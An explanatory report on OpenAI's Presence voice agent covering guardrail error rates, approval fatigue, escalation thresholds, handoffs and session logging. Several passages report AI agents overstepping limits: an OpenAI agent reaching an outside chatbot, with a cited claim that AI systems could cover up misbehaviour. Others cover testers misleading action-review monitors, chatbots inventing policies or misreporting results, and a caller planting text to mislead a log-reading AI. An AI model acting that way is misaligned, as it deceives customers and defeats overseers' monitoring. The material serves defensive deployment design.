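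Most failures in this study occurred because the agent did not recover from an error or failed lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10% of failures, on average, the agent changed the wrong record or made the wrong change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts. Such wrong changes made up 1.9% of its failures, or about 0.8% of all its attempts, although some of its other failures may also have involved wrong changes. The simulated customers were cooperative, so the study did not test how the models would handle people trying to cheat.

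OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for Presence. Its telephone agent resolves 75% of issues without staff, but this rate does not measure whether the agent follows policy, since it can resolve an issue by granting a refund that the policy forbids.

### Why most guardrail alarms are false

Because the model will sometimes misapply the policy, a company may add a guardrail to look for bad sessions. Even an accurate guardrail produces mostly false alarms when bad sessions are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are bad, and the guardrail catches 95% of the bad sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It flags 95 bad sessions and 999 good ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are real.

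In general, if a share *r* of sessions is bad, and the guardrail catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of real alarms is:

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

Catching all 100 bad sessions would raise the share of flagged sessions that are bad only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of good sessions would raise it to 49%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured error rates for a model that reviews the actions of Anthropic's coding agent before they run. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped. At those rates, the guardrail in the example would catch 83 bad sessions and raise about 400 false alarms, so about 17% of its alarms would be real. The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions.

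These rates apply to single actions, and one session can contain many. If a check wrongly flags 0.4% of actions, it will wrongly flag about 4% of good sessions with ten actions each, assuming the errors are independent. A company should ask whether a vendor's error rate is per action or per session.

Anthropic reduced false alarms by checking actions in two stages. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower check with written reasoning then reviewed every action the first had flagged. The second check cut false alarms to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

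The harm from false alarms depends on what the guardrail does next. If it ends the call, 999 innocent customers lose their service. If it sends the case to staff, they have to review about 11 of every 1,000 sessions, which many companies could manage. But only one in every 11 or 12 of those cases would be a real problem, so staff might stop looking carefully.

### When a check does not answer

A guardrail or permission check can also crash, time out or return something unreadable. The company has to choose in advance whether the action then goes ahead (failing open) or stops (failing closed). OpenAI says Codex fails closed when its automatic reviewer breaks down or the review times out. It has not published what Presence does in these cases.

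For refunds, failing closed is usually right, because a delayed refund is easier to fix than a wrong one. But a fault in one program then halts all refunds and leaves staff with many waiting customers. Failing closed also lets an attacker stop the service by overloading the check.

When a guardrail is down, blocking an action is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. If a bank customer reports a stolen card, refusing to freeze it lets the thief keep spending. A mistaken freeze is a nuisance, but the bank can reverse it, so it might allow the freeze and review it later. The right default depends on which mistake is worse for each action, so a single setting for the whole agent would be wrong for some actions.

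A refund request can time out even after the payment software has completed the refund, and an agent that tries again will pay the customer twice. Giving each refund a unique reference number lets the software identify the second request as a repeat. The agent should also tell the customer that the refund is unconfirmed.

### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve every action can be less safe than it looks, because people who see a long series of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission to run commands. Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Among users, 62% had skipped all permission prompts at some point or told the program to stop asking about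 a type of command.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers got one request per session to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

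Anthropic was promoting that automatic check. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because the project was artificial and they had nothing of their own at risk. A supervisor approving refunds with the company's money might do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more troubling for customer service, because a supervisor in a busy call centre could easily see 50 requests in a shift.

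OpenAI found similar habits among Codex users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who approved commands they did not understand, and others who wrote rules so broad they allowed almost anything. OpenAI responded by giving most approvals to a second AI agent. In an example based on internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a person. The second agent approved 713 of these and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so only three reached the user.

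The reviewer caught 90.3% of staged cases in which the coding agent went too far, but testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. If a company using Presence wants a person to judge certain actions, it should state that in its rules, because "approval" could also come from a program.

A better response to fatigue is to ask people less often and about more important decisions. Firm technical limits can make many requests unnecessary. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* reports that permission requests fell by 84% after Anthropic confined its coding agent to a restricted area of the computer. People also seem to engage more with larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual requests. Part of that gap must reflect preference, since users can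 reject a safe plan because they dislike it.

Suppose the telephone company's agent proposes 300 refunds a day, 30 of them over $50. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take ten hours, and reviewing only those over $50 would take one. If the company reviewed only the larger refunds, it would rely on the daily payment limit to contain losses from the other 270. It could also check whether its supervisors are paying attention by occasionally inserting a refund request they should reject, much as Anthropic's study did.

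### What the agent says

These limits on actions don't stop an agent from saying something false. A billing agent without permission to issue account credit can still promise a customer a $200 credit, and the customer may act on that promise.

In February 2024, Air Canada lost a case over a false statement by its chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not give the reduction after travel. When it refused to pay, Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

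In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but an agent that repeats the same error to thousands of customers could cost a company far more.

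In the second case, in April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI program for writing code, were logged out when they switched between computers. An AI support agent using the name Sam told one of them by email that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and the real cause was a technical fault. By the time the company corrected the statement and apologised, the reply had spread online and several users had said they were cancelling.

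Neither chatbot needed access to a customer's account to cause the harm, so narrower permissions would not have helped. An agent can also misreport actions it carried out correctly. In one of OpenRouter's airline examples, GPT-4o mini made all five of the booking changes a customer wanted but reported a saving of $14,965 instead of $23,553.

A company can reduce this risk by controlling where the agent's statements come from. The software can insert refund amounts from the payment system's response, and the agent can quote policy word for word from an approved document. A guardrail can compare each of the agent's replies with those sources before the customer sees it. In chat, this adds a second or two. On the phone, that delay makes conversation awkward, but a guardrail that runs while the agent is speaking may catch a false promise only after the customer has heard it. For calls, the company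 may have to settle for a quick spoken correction and written confirmation of anything the agent has promised.

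## How the agent hands a case to a person

Some callers, such as the one with a $400 duplicate charge or the one whose phone number changed yesterday, have to speak to staff. Escalation is the decision that a case needs a person, and the handoff is the transfer of the case and its context to that person. Either can go wrong on its own. An agent may be right to escalate but transfer the caller to a line that nobody answers, or it may escalate a question it could have settled itself and pass on a complete and accurate account of it.

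### What triggers an escalation

OpenAI writes in its help article that a Presence agent can escalate a case when "a policy, risk, or workflow requires human judgment". It does not define these three grounds, but the telephone company's billing agent can illustrate how they might differ. A policy trigger could be the company's rule that staff handle every refund over $100. A risk trigger could be a sign of fraud or harm, such as a caller who depends on the phone line for a medical alarm. A workflow trigger could be a step that the agent has no permission to take, such as changing bank details.

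Software can apply most policy and workflow triggers because it can look up the refund amount and the agent's permissions. Risk is harder to detect because the only sign may be something the caller says in passing, which a model has to notice. A model also has to judge vague grounds such as complexity. OpenAI says on its product page that a claims agent will route "complex or higher-risk cases to specialists", so someone has to define "complex".

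OpenAI's list does not include a caller's request for a person, although a company could make it a policy trigger. According to the help article, an agent can also escalate to "another support path" instead of a person. This might be a web form or another automated channel, so escalation does not guarantee that the caller reaches a person.

The number of handoffs depends partly on what the agent can access. An agent that cannot open contracts has to hand every question about them to a person, so a company that wants fewer handoffs will be tempted to give the agent more permissions.

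### What staff need to receive

OpenAI promises "structured context for the receiving team" but has not published what this contains, and it designs handoffs with each customer. The table is therefore an inference about what a staff member would need to continue the $400 case without starting again. Its entries are illustrative.

| Item | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Caller passed the code check at 10:42 | Identity system |
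| Request | Refund of a second $400 charge in March | Model's summary |
| Facts | Two charges of $400 on 3 March, one phone line on the account | Billing system |
| Actions | No refund issued or attempted | Payment system |
| Promises | Agent said staff would decide | Transcript |
| Reason for handoff | Amount is over the agent's limit | Permission check |
| Decision needed | Is the second charge a duplicate? | Model's summary |

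The model should write as little of the handoff as possible, because a model that gives a customer the wrong figure for a saving, as GPT-4o mini did in the airline test, can also give staff wrong facts. Software can copy the identity check, the charges and any refunds directly from the company's systems. The handoff especially needs to include unfinished actions. If it omits a refund request that timed out, staff may refund the customer twice.

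A handoff can also help an attacker, because staff can do things the agent can't. Suppose a caller tells the agent that a shop assistant has already checked their passport. If the model's summary includes "identity confirmed in store", a staff member may assume the company verified this and change the bank details. This is the confused-deputy problem again, with a person misusing their authority on someone else's behalf. The handoff should separate what the company's systems confirmed from what the caller said. Staff should also check the caller's identity again before doing anything the company doesn't trust the agent to do.

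The case should stay open until a person accepts it. During working hours, the agent can keep the caller on the line until someone picks up. At night, it can open a ticket and give the caller a reference number and a time by which someone will reply. Once a person has accepted the case, the software should block the agent from taking further action, so that the agent and the person don't both issue a refund.

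### A rule for when to escalate

A company can decide which cases to escalate by comparing the average cost of each choice. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a case wrong, *q* the chance that a person does, *L* the loss from an error and *h* the extra cost of human handling. Leaving the case with the agent costs *pL* on average, while escalating it costs *qL* + *h*. Escalation is cheaper when:

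(*p* − *q*)*L* > *h*

Dividing by *L* shows that the agent should escalate when *p* is greater than the threshold *q* + *h*/*L*. If a person makes a mistake in 2% of cases, a mistake costs $200 and human handling costs $8, then *h*/*L* is 4%, and the agent should escalate when its chance of error is above 6%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much a mistake would cost. It falls to 2.4% for a $2,000 mistake and rises to 42% for a $20 one. A company that applied one threshold to every case would send staff too many small problems and too few serious ones.

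The $8 figure is invented, but published estimates are similar. The Chinese trade-press article *OpenAI亲自下场搅动千亿AI客服市场* (钟, 2026) quotes figures from the research firm Gartner of $13.50 for a contact handled with human help and $1.84 for AI self-service. Using the $11.66 difference would raise the threshold from 6% to about 8%.

The rule treats a mistake as equally harmful whoever makes it, but an agent may repeat its mistake in thousands of calls before anyone notices. *h* should also include the caller's waiting time. Some harms can't sensibly be given a value, such as giving a customer's new address to a violent former partner. For these, the company should set a fixed trigger that applies however confident the agent is.

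### Whether an agent knows when it may be wrong

To apply the rule, the agent has to estimate *p* before the outcome of the case is known. Suppose its real chance of error is 15%, but it estimates 3% and keeps the case. With the figures above, this costs the company $18 more on average than escalating. If the real chance is 1% but the agent estimates 10%, it will escalate, which costs $10 more on average than keeping the case.

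Estimates like these are useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

OpenAI's newest models often guess when they should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra also gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can have broad factual knowledge and still often guess when it should decline.

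Progress on this measure has been uneven. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later model's figure in November was 59%, but it comes from version 1.1 of the test, so it may not be exactly comparable with the September results.

A low rate is not enough to make an agent good. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in a ranking by Artificial Analysis. A model that declined every question would score 0%, but a customer-service agent that did this would send every call to staff.

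The hallucination rate also depends on the test. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI then changed. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51%. The gap is too large to be noise, and is probably because the two tests use different questions and count failures differently. A telephone company could not use either figure to predict how often its agent will guess about a bill.

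These results are even harder to apply to Presence, because a Presence agent can consult approved documents and account records and so relies less on memory than a model taking AA-Omniscience. OpenAI also does not publish the model configuration, and the help article says it "may change as the workflow evolves". A change of model could alter how often an agent escalates even if the company's rules stay the same, so the company should measure the escalation rate again after each change.

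A company can also estimate *p* without asking the model, by having staff review past duplicate-charge cases and count the agent's mistakes. Six mistakes in 100 cases would suggest an error rate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%, too wide a range to show whether it is above or below the threshold. Sixty mistakes in 1,000 cases would narrow the range to between about 5% and 8%.

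This method gives one error rate for each category of requests, so it misses differences between individual calls. It works best when the agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, as Claude Opus 5's were in the study of 507 business tasks. Software can also use warning signs from the live call, such as a failed lookup or a caller who has asked the same question three times.

### The figures for OpenAI's phone line

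OpenAI reports a 75% resolution rate for its English-language phone line. It also said in the launch announcement that the improvement process that uses Codex cut human handoffs by 15 percentage points in 10 days. According to OpenAI, the agent met or exceeded its benchmarks for frontline human support within weeks, but OpenAI has not published those benchmarks.

Some press reports misstated the 75% figure, which is the share of issues the agent resolves on OpenAI's English phone line. SiliconANGLE reported that Presence "processes about 75%" of OpenAI's inbound support requests. That wording extends the figure to chat, email and other languages, and processing a request is a looser test than resolving an issue. 钟 changed "issues" to calls, although one call can raise several issues. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches Presence for enterprise voice agents*, correctly limited both figures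 to the English phone line.

Even when reported correctly, the 75% is difficult to interpret because OpenAI has not explained which calls it counts as issues or what it means by "resolved". A caller who hangs up before explaining the problem may or may not count as an issue. The agent might ask callers whether it solved their problem, or the software might count any call that ended without a request for a person as resolved.

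Abandoned and repeat calls could make the resolution rate look much higher than it is. Suppose 1,000 people call, each about one problem, and the software counts 750 of the problems (75%) as resolved because those callers never reached a person. If 100 of those callers hung up in frustration and another 100 called back about the same problem, the agent solved at most 550 problems, or 55%.

OpenAI may have difficulty tracing repeat calls. *AI phone support*, its help article about this line, says the company separates callers' conversations from the phone numbers they used. OpenAI could still count repeat calls before removing the numbers, or match them through verified accounts, but it has not said whether it does either.

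### A phone line without live transfers

In the same article, OpenAI says the phone line cannot "connect you to a live agent, initiate an escalation or account review". Callers who need more help must use another channel and complete the process there themselves. OpenAI had published this limit by early September 2026, less than two months after it announced the fall in "human handoffs".

The two statements are hard to reconcile. The line may have offered live transfers in July and stopped later. Or OpenAI may count it as a handoff when the agent tells a caller to contact support elsewhere. The help article may also understate what the service can do.

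If callers have to start again elsewhere, neither the call nor its context moves to a person, so this is not a handoff in the ordinary sense. For example, the article tells someone with a compromised account to open the chat on OpenAI's help pages. According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, a virtual assistant answers that chat first, and a human agent may join if it can't resolve the problem. The caller would then explain the problem to two automated systems before reaching a person.

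OpenAI says the one named deployment in operation does not currently transfer callers to staff, which weakens the evidence for Presence's handoff controls. Other companies' deployments may include live transfers, since OpenAI offers "human escalation paths" as a feature, but the company has not published results from any of them.

### What a fall in handoffs can mean

OpenAI did not publish the handoff rate from before the 15-point drop. If the 75% describes the line after the drop, and every other issue went to a person, the rate fell from 40% to 25%, but both assumptions are guesses. The starting rate matters because a fall from 40% to 25% would remove more than a third of the handoffs, while a fall from 90% to 75% would remove only a sixth.

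Even with the starting rate, a reader could not tell whether the change helped callers. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 calls need a person and handoffs fall from 400 to 250. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Per 1,000 calls | Before | After, if the agent stops making needless transfers | After, if the agent stops making needed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total handoffs | 400 | 250 | 250 |
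| Needed handoffs made | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Needless handoffs | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Needed handoffs missed | 0 | 0 | 150 |

The same handoff rate can mean that 150 callers avoided waiting for a person they didn't need, or that 150 callers who needed a person didn't get one. In the second case, if the agent gets half of the cases wrong and each mistake costs $200, the company loses $15,000. Having staff handle all 150 cases would have cost $1,800, including the occasional human mistake.

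A company can tell the two outcomes apart by reviewing calls that the agent kept. In the worse outcome, 150 of the 750 kept calls needed a person, so a random sample of 75 would contain about 15 of them. Finding none would be reassuring, but up to about 4% of the kept calls, or 30 of the 750, could still have needed a person.

Ten days is also too short to detect some mistakes. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a duplicate charge will disappear, the customer may find out only from next month's bill. The mix of calls can also change in that time. A brief outage might bring in hundreds of callers with the same easy question, which would lower the handoff rate without any improvement in the agent.

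Fewer handoffs may still reflect real improvement. New agents often transfer callers needlessly because nobody has given them the answer to a common question, and adding it would quickly reduce handoffs. To find out whether this has happened, a company should track missed and needless handoffs separately. If it rewards its team only for a lower total, the team can meet the target by making it harder for callers to reach a person.

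### An email thread that never escalated

In *OpenAI's Support Is an AI*, Iglovikov describes an email exchange with OpenAI's support service that shows what missed escalation can look like for a customer. The exchange took place in April 2026, three months before Presence launched. Iglovikov maintains Albumentations, a free software library for processing images. OpenAI had emailed to offer six months of ChatGPT Pro, but the activation page said the promotion was not available for Iglovikov's plan.

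Iglovikov asked whether the benefit had reached the account. Over four rounds, support explained the programme's general terms and listed possible causes, but never said that anyone had checked the account. Iglovikov's questions became more specific each time, and in the last message Iglovikov asked support to escalate the case to the responsible team if it could not check directly. The final reply suggested trying the activation link again and did not mention escalation. The problem was still unresolved when Iglovikov published a description of the exchange.

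The replies carried a person's name, but Iglovikov concluded that an AI agent wrote them, partly because the third reply included the sentence "this is automatically reviewed by our system". "This" could refer to the emails or to the application for the benefit. The repetitive answers could have come from an AI agent or from a person pasting in standard text.

This is one customer's account of one email thread, and nothing shows that the email channel ran on Presence. The two are connected indirectly, because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the same building blocks powered its support by chat, email and voice. In that 2025 account, an engineer on the support team said "we know when the model shouldn't answer". If a model wrote the replies in the thread, the thread is a counterexample to the engineer's claim.

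Users posted similar complaints on OpenAI's community forum in November 2026, including a thread about repetitive responses with "no confirmed escalation". Dissatisfied customers are more likely to post, so the complaints do not show how common the problem is.

Fixed triggers would have caught this case without any estimate of the agent's confidence, because the customer explicitly asked for escalation and had asked the same question several times. The sender also seems to have lacked access to the account's status, and an agent can't answer the question without it, however well it reasons. Limiting an agent's access is safe for customers only if the agent hands a person the questions it can't answer without that access.

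### Staffing for a surge

An agent can answer thousands of calls at once, but the cases it hands off still have to wait for staff. Insurance Australia Group (IAG) faces this problem after storms and floods. According to iTnews' *IAG turns to OpenAI Presence for faster disaster claims response*, IAG plans to have voice agents take simple claims unrelated to a disaster so that its specialists can reach disaster victims sooner. When IAG announced the plan in July, it was still designing the system and aimed to introduce it by December 2026.

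Giving the agent the ordinary claims is sensible, because people then deal with the callers who most need judgment and sympathy. The agent still has to recognise which claims are ordinary, since a caller who reports water in the kitchen may have a leaking dishwasher or live on a flooded street.

Work for staff can grow faster than the number of calls. Suppose an insurer's agent hands 250 of 1,000 calls to staff on a normal day, and each takes a person ten minutes, or about 42 hours in total. After a storm, the insurer gets 5,000 calls, and the agent hands over 40% of them because more are complicated. Staff now have 2,000 cases and about 333 hours of work, which is eight times the normal amount from five times as many calls.

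Waiting times also rise steeply as staff approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with one person handling cases that average ten minutes, the average wait is 40 minutes when that person is busy 80% of the time and 190 minutes at 95%. Larger teams have much shorter waits, but those waits also rise sharply near capacity.

Long queues also raise the escalation threshold. If waiting raises the cost of human handling from $8 to $30, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 6% to 17%. The agent would then keep riskier cases when callers are most vulnerable. An insurer could prevent this with fixed triggers that apply regardless of the queue, such as when a caller is injured or has nowhere to sleep.

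The other remedy is extra staff. IAG said in *Supporting customers through east coast severe weather* that it had additional claims consultants standing by. It will need them even with a good agent, because the agent may fail during a storm. S&P Global's *Australia's general insurers scale up AI as regulators urge risk management* (2026) reports that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has urged boards to ensure that critical operations supported by AI have fallback processes. An insurer staffed only for the quarter of calls that its agent usually passes on could not handle every call if the agent stopped working.

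### Keeping staff in practice

An agent that resolves 75% of cases reduces the work for staff by less than 75%, because it takes the easy cases. Suppose 750 of 1,000 cases take a person 5 minutes each and the other 250 take 20 minutes each. An agent that resolves all the easy ones removes 3,750 of 8,750 minutes, or 43% of the work. If the company then cut its staff by 75%, the remaining staff would have less than half the time they needed.

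The cases left for people are also harder. New staff usually learn on simple cases, and experienced staff use them as a rest between difficult ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem at industrial plants in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but they still have to step in when something unusual happens.

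Evidence from medicine supports the concern. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of patients examined without it. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and support staff use different skills from doctors.

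If staff in a call centre lose practice, *q* rises. With the earlier figures, an increase from 2% to 5% would raise the escalation threshold from 6% to 9%. The agent would then keep more cases, and staff would get even less practice. A company can interrupt this cycle by sending staff a random share of the easy calls. This costs money, but it lets the company compare the agent directly with its staff.

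OpenAI wants support staff to spend less time on routine cases and more on improving the system, for example by proposing new tests. Designing tests keeps staff thinking about customers' problems, but it doesn't give them practice calming an angry caller. A company that expects staff to take over difficult calls should make sure they still take some.

### Rights to reach a person

In some places, the law limits how far a company can rely on its own escalation rules. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The article could apply to an agent that rejects an insurance claim by itself, but probably not to one that refuses a $40 refund.

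A more specific EU rule, in Directive 2023/2673, has applied since 19 June 2026 to financial services sold to consumers at a distance. When the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, customers can ask to deal with a person before they sign the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The rule would cover a bank's chat agent that explains a loan, but an AI agent on an ordinary phone line may not count as an online tool.

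In December 2025, Spain passed a law that bars large companies from relying only on automated systems to answer customers and lets callers ask for a person. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI and to transfer callers to a person in the United States on request.

Where such a right applies, a request for a person must override the cost calculation. Software should detect the request or provide a button for it, so that the transfer doesn't depend on a model that may continue the conversation instead. Some callers will ask for a person out of habit, including many whose problems the agent could have solved in a minute. A company can tell callers how long the wait is and let them continue with the agent without losing their place in the queue.

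## What session logs record and what they can show

Most issues on OpenAI's phone line never reach a member of staff. A company with similar results would depend on its session logs to find out how the agent handled those cases. What it could learn would depend on which details the software saves and how many sessions someone reviews.

### What OpenAI says Presence keeps

OpenAI lists "session records, action histories, and quality signals" among the controls a deployment can include, but does not define them. A session record is presumably the conversation, as audio, a transcript or both. An action history is probably the list of tool calls and their results. Quality signals could be grader scores, customer ratings or counts of repeat calls. Each deployment has its own settings for logging, masking, retention, access and storage location.

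One picture in the launch announcement is an OpenAI mockup of a support conversation with the related tool action, and another shows health metrics and an analysis of what customers wanted. The pictures suggest that staff can see an action next to the conversation that led to it.

OpenAI's other agents have better-documented logs. Elastic's software for storing and searching logs can import records of ChatGPT Workspace Agents' runs, memory use and calls to connected systems. *Observability and usage*, an OpenAI guide for developers using its Agents API, describes a live stream of events and a saved history of each session.

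According to the guide, developers also cannot tell from the saved history whether a command's output was cut short. If a billing log had the same fault, an investigator might see one charge on an account and miss a second that came after the cut. OpenAI has not said whether Presence uses this API.

### One refund as a log entry

The entry below records the earlier example's $90 refund, which needed a supervisor's approval. The details are invented, and the choice of fields is an inference about what an investigator would need.

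| Field | Example entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Account 7734, code check passed at 14:03:55 | Did the agent verify the caller before opening the invoices? |
| Agent version | Billing agent 12 | Which other sessions may have the same fault? |
| Policy version | Refund policy 7 | Did the rules in force that day allow this refund? |
| Tool call | Refund $90 for the second charge on invoice 2291 | Did the model request the wrong refund, or did the payment software make the mistake? |
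| Result | $90 paid to the original card | Did the money move? |
| Checks | Permission check passed twice, guardrail raised no alarm | Did a check miss the problem, or did it never run? |
| Approver | Supervisor 31, a person | Who made the decision? |
| Times | Requested 14:07:12, approved 14:08:40, paid 14:08:42 | Did the approval come before the payment? |

Suppose a reviewer discovers two months later that the customer has two phone lines, so the second charge was correct. The tool call and result show that the payment software did what the model requested. To find the cause of the mistaken refund, the reviewer needs the invoice data that the model received earlier in the call. If the data included the second line, the model misread it; otherwise, engineers need to fix the billing lookup. The reviewer can't tell which happened from a log that records only the refund.

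Staff can use the agent's version number to narrow the search for similar mistakes. If version 12 ran for nine of the past 60 days, they can start with the refunds from those nine days. The number has to change whenever the model, instructions, approved documents or permissions change, because any of these can affect the agent's decisions.

The approver field should record whether the approver was a person or a program. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a guide to the logs of OpenAI's coding agent, describes a field that does this for commands. The log should also keep what the approver saw, because a supervisor who received a summary saying "charged twice" may have made a sensible decision based on false information.

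Blocked attempts belong in the log too. If a caller asks for invoices from three other accounts and the billing system refuses each time, nobody loses anything, but the attempts may be the first sign of an attack.

A transcript of a phone call may not be enough to explain a mistake. If separate software produces the transcript, it can differ from the audio the voice model received, for example with "fifteen" in place of "fifty". A recording would show which word was spoken. Investigators may also want any reasoning the model wrote out before acting, though *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that such reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do.

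### Investigation, detection and improvement

A company can use the same session log to investigate an incident, detect trouble as it happens or improve the agent. An investigator needs every detail of a few sessions, perhaps months later. To detect trouble, the company needs only a few details from every session, but within minutes. To improve the agent, including through the changes Codex proposes, it needs comparable information from many sessions, but often doesn't need customers' names.

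OpenAI (2026) describes how it monitors Codex on its own computers. Separate security software raises an alert when Codex does something unusual. An AI agent then reads the Codex logs, including the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team. Ordinary security logs can show that a file changed, and the Codex logs help the team work out why.

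A telephone company could similarly set its payment system to send an alert when refunds in one hour reach double their usual number. Staff would then read the session logs to see whether a billing fault had charged many people twice or callers were all telling the same false story.

Even when a problem is detected quickly, it can take a long time for anyone to stop the agent. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), published by the AI evaluator METR, cites an OpenAI incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

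The refund's result enters the log only after the payment software has acted, so reading the log later cannot prevent the refund. A log only preserves evidence unless monitoring triggers a response. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review.

Reviewing session logs quickly can still stop an error from repeating. A fault that causes four wrong $40 refunds an hour costs $80 if someone stops it after half an hour, and $960 if nobody notices for six hours.

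A company can also give staff time to review the log by delaying the agent's actions. If the payment software holds each refund for an hour, staff who spot a problem can cancel the refund before the money leaves. Most customers would hardly notice an extra hour on a card refund. But a delay would defeat the purpose of freezing a stolen card, and it cannot help with anything the agent says aloud.

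### How much a sample can show

Software can check every session for some rule violations, such as refunds over $50 without an approval or invoice lookups before the identity check. Judging whether a caller's explanation justified a refund is much harder to automate. An automated grader can score every session, but it makes mistakes, so people still need to read a sample.

Suppose staff review 300 randomly chosen sessions and find no violations. If a share *r* of all sessions contains a violation, the chance of finding none in *n* sessions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

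*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If staff find no violations in 300 sessions, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 1%. A company with 100,000 sessions could still have about 1,000 violations. The true number may be much lower, but the sample isn't large enough to show that. If staff had found one violation among the 300, the limit would be about 1.6%.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 sessions is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 2%. A company can test its reviewers the same way as its supervisors, by slipping sessions with known mistakes into the sample.

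Finding rare events requires far larger samples. Staff would have to review about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of something that happens in 1 of 10,000. At five minutes each, reviewing 300 sessions takes 25 hours, while reviewing 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

Reviewing a random sample of sessions is a good way to measure common mistakes, but it is likely to miss rare, serious problems. To find those, staff should pick sessions with warning signs, such as several refunds just below the approval limit or a blocked request for another customer's account. The company still needs the random sample to estimate its overall error rate, because sessions chosen for looking suspicious don't represent the rest.

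OpenAI describes both production sessions and escalations as ways to reveal gaps. Reviewing only the escalated sessions can miss errors, because an agent that is confidently wrong is unlikely to escalate. A customer who receives an undeserved refund also has no reason to complain, and may even give the agent a high rating.

Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions, of which the agent escalates 25,000. Wrong refunds occur in 1,000 sessions, but only 100 of these are among the escalated ones. Staff who review only the escalated sessions will find an error rate of 0.4%, less than half the true rate of 1%, and will miss 900 wrong refunds. A random sample of 300 sessions the agent did not escalate would have a 97% chance of including at least one wrong refund.

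### Who should write the log

The software around the agent should write the log, because the model's account may be wrong. In the study of 507 business tasks, agents sometimes continued as if a failed action had worked, and a log based on their accounts would repeat the mistake. A caller might also persuade the agent to write that a supervisor had approved a refund. The identity system, approval tool and payment software can each record their part of the session directly. The model's notes are still useful, but the log should label them as written by the model.

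The software should record each request before sending it and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between while issuing a refund, staff can see the unfinished entry and check whether the refund went through. A system that records only completed actions might have no record of that refund.

Rein argues that an AI system's transcripts, reasoning and actions should count as untrusted input, and that the systems recording and displaying them are critical to security. To Rein, current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs. For a billing agent, a dishonest caller is probably the more immediate threat. The caller could claim that reviewers have already cleared the session, hoping to mislead an AI that reads the transcript later.

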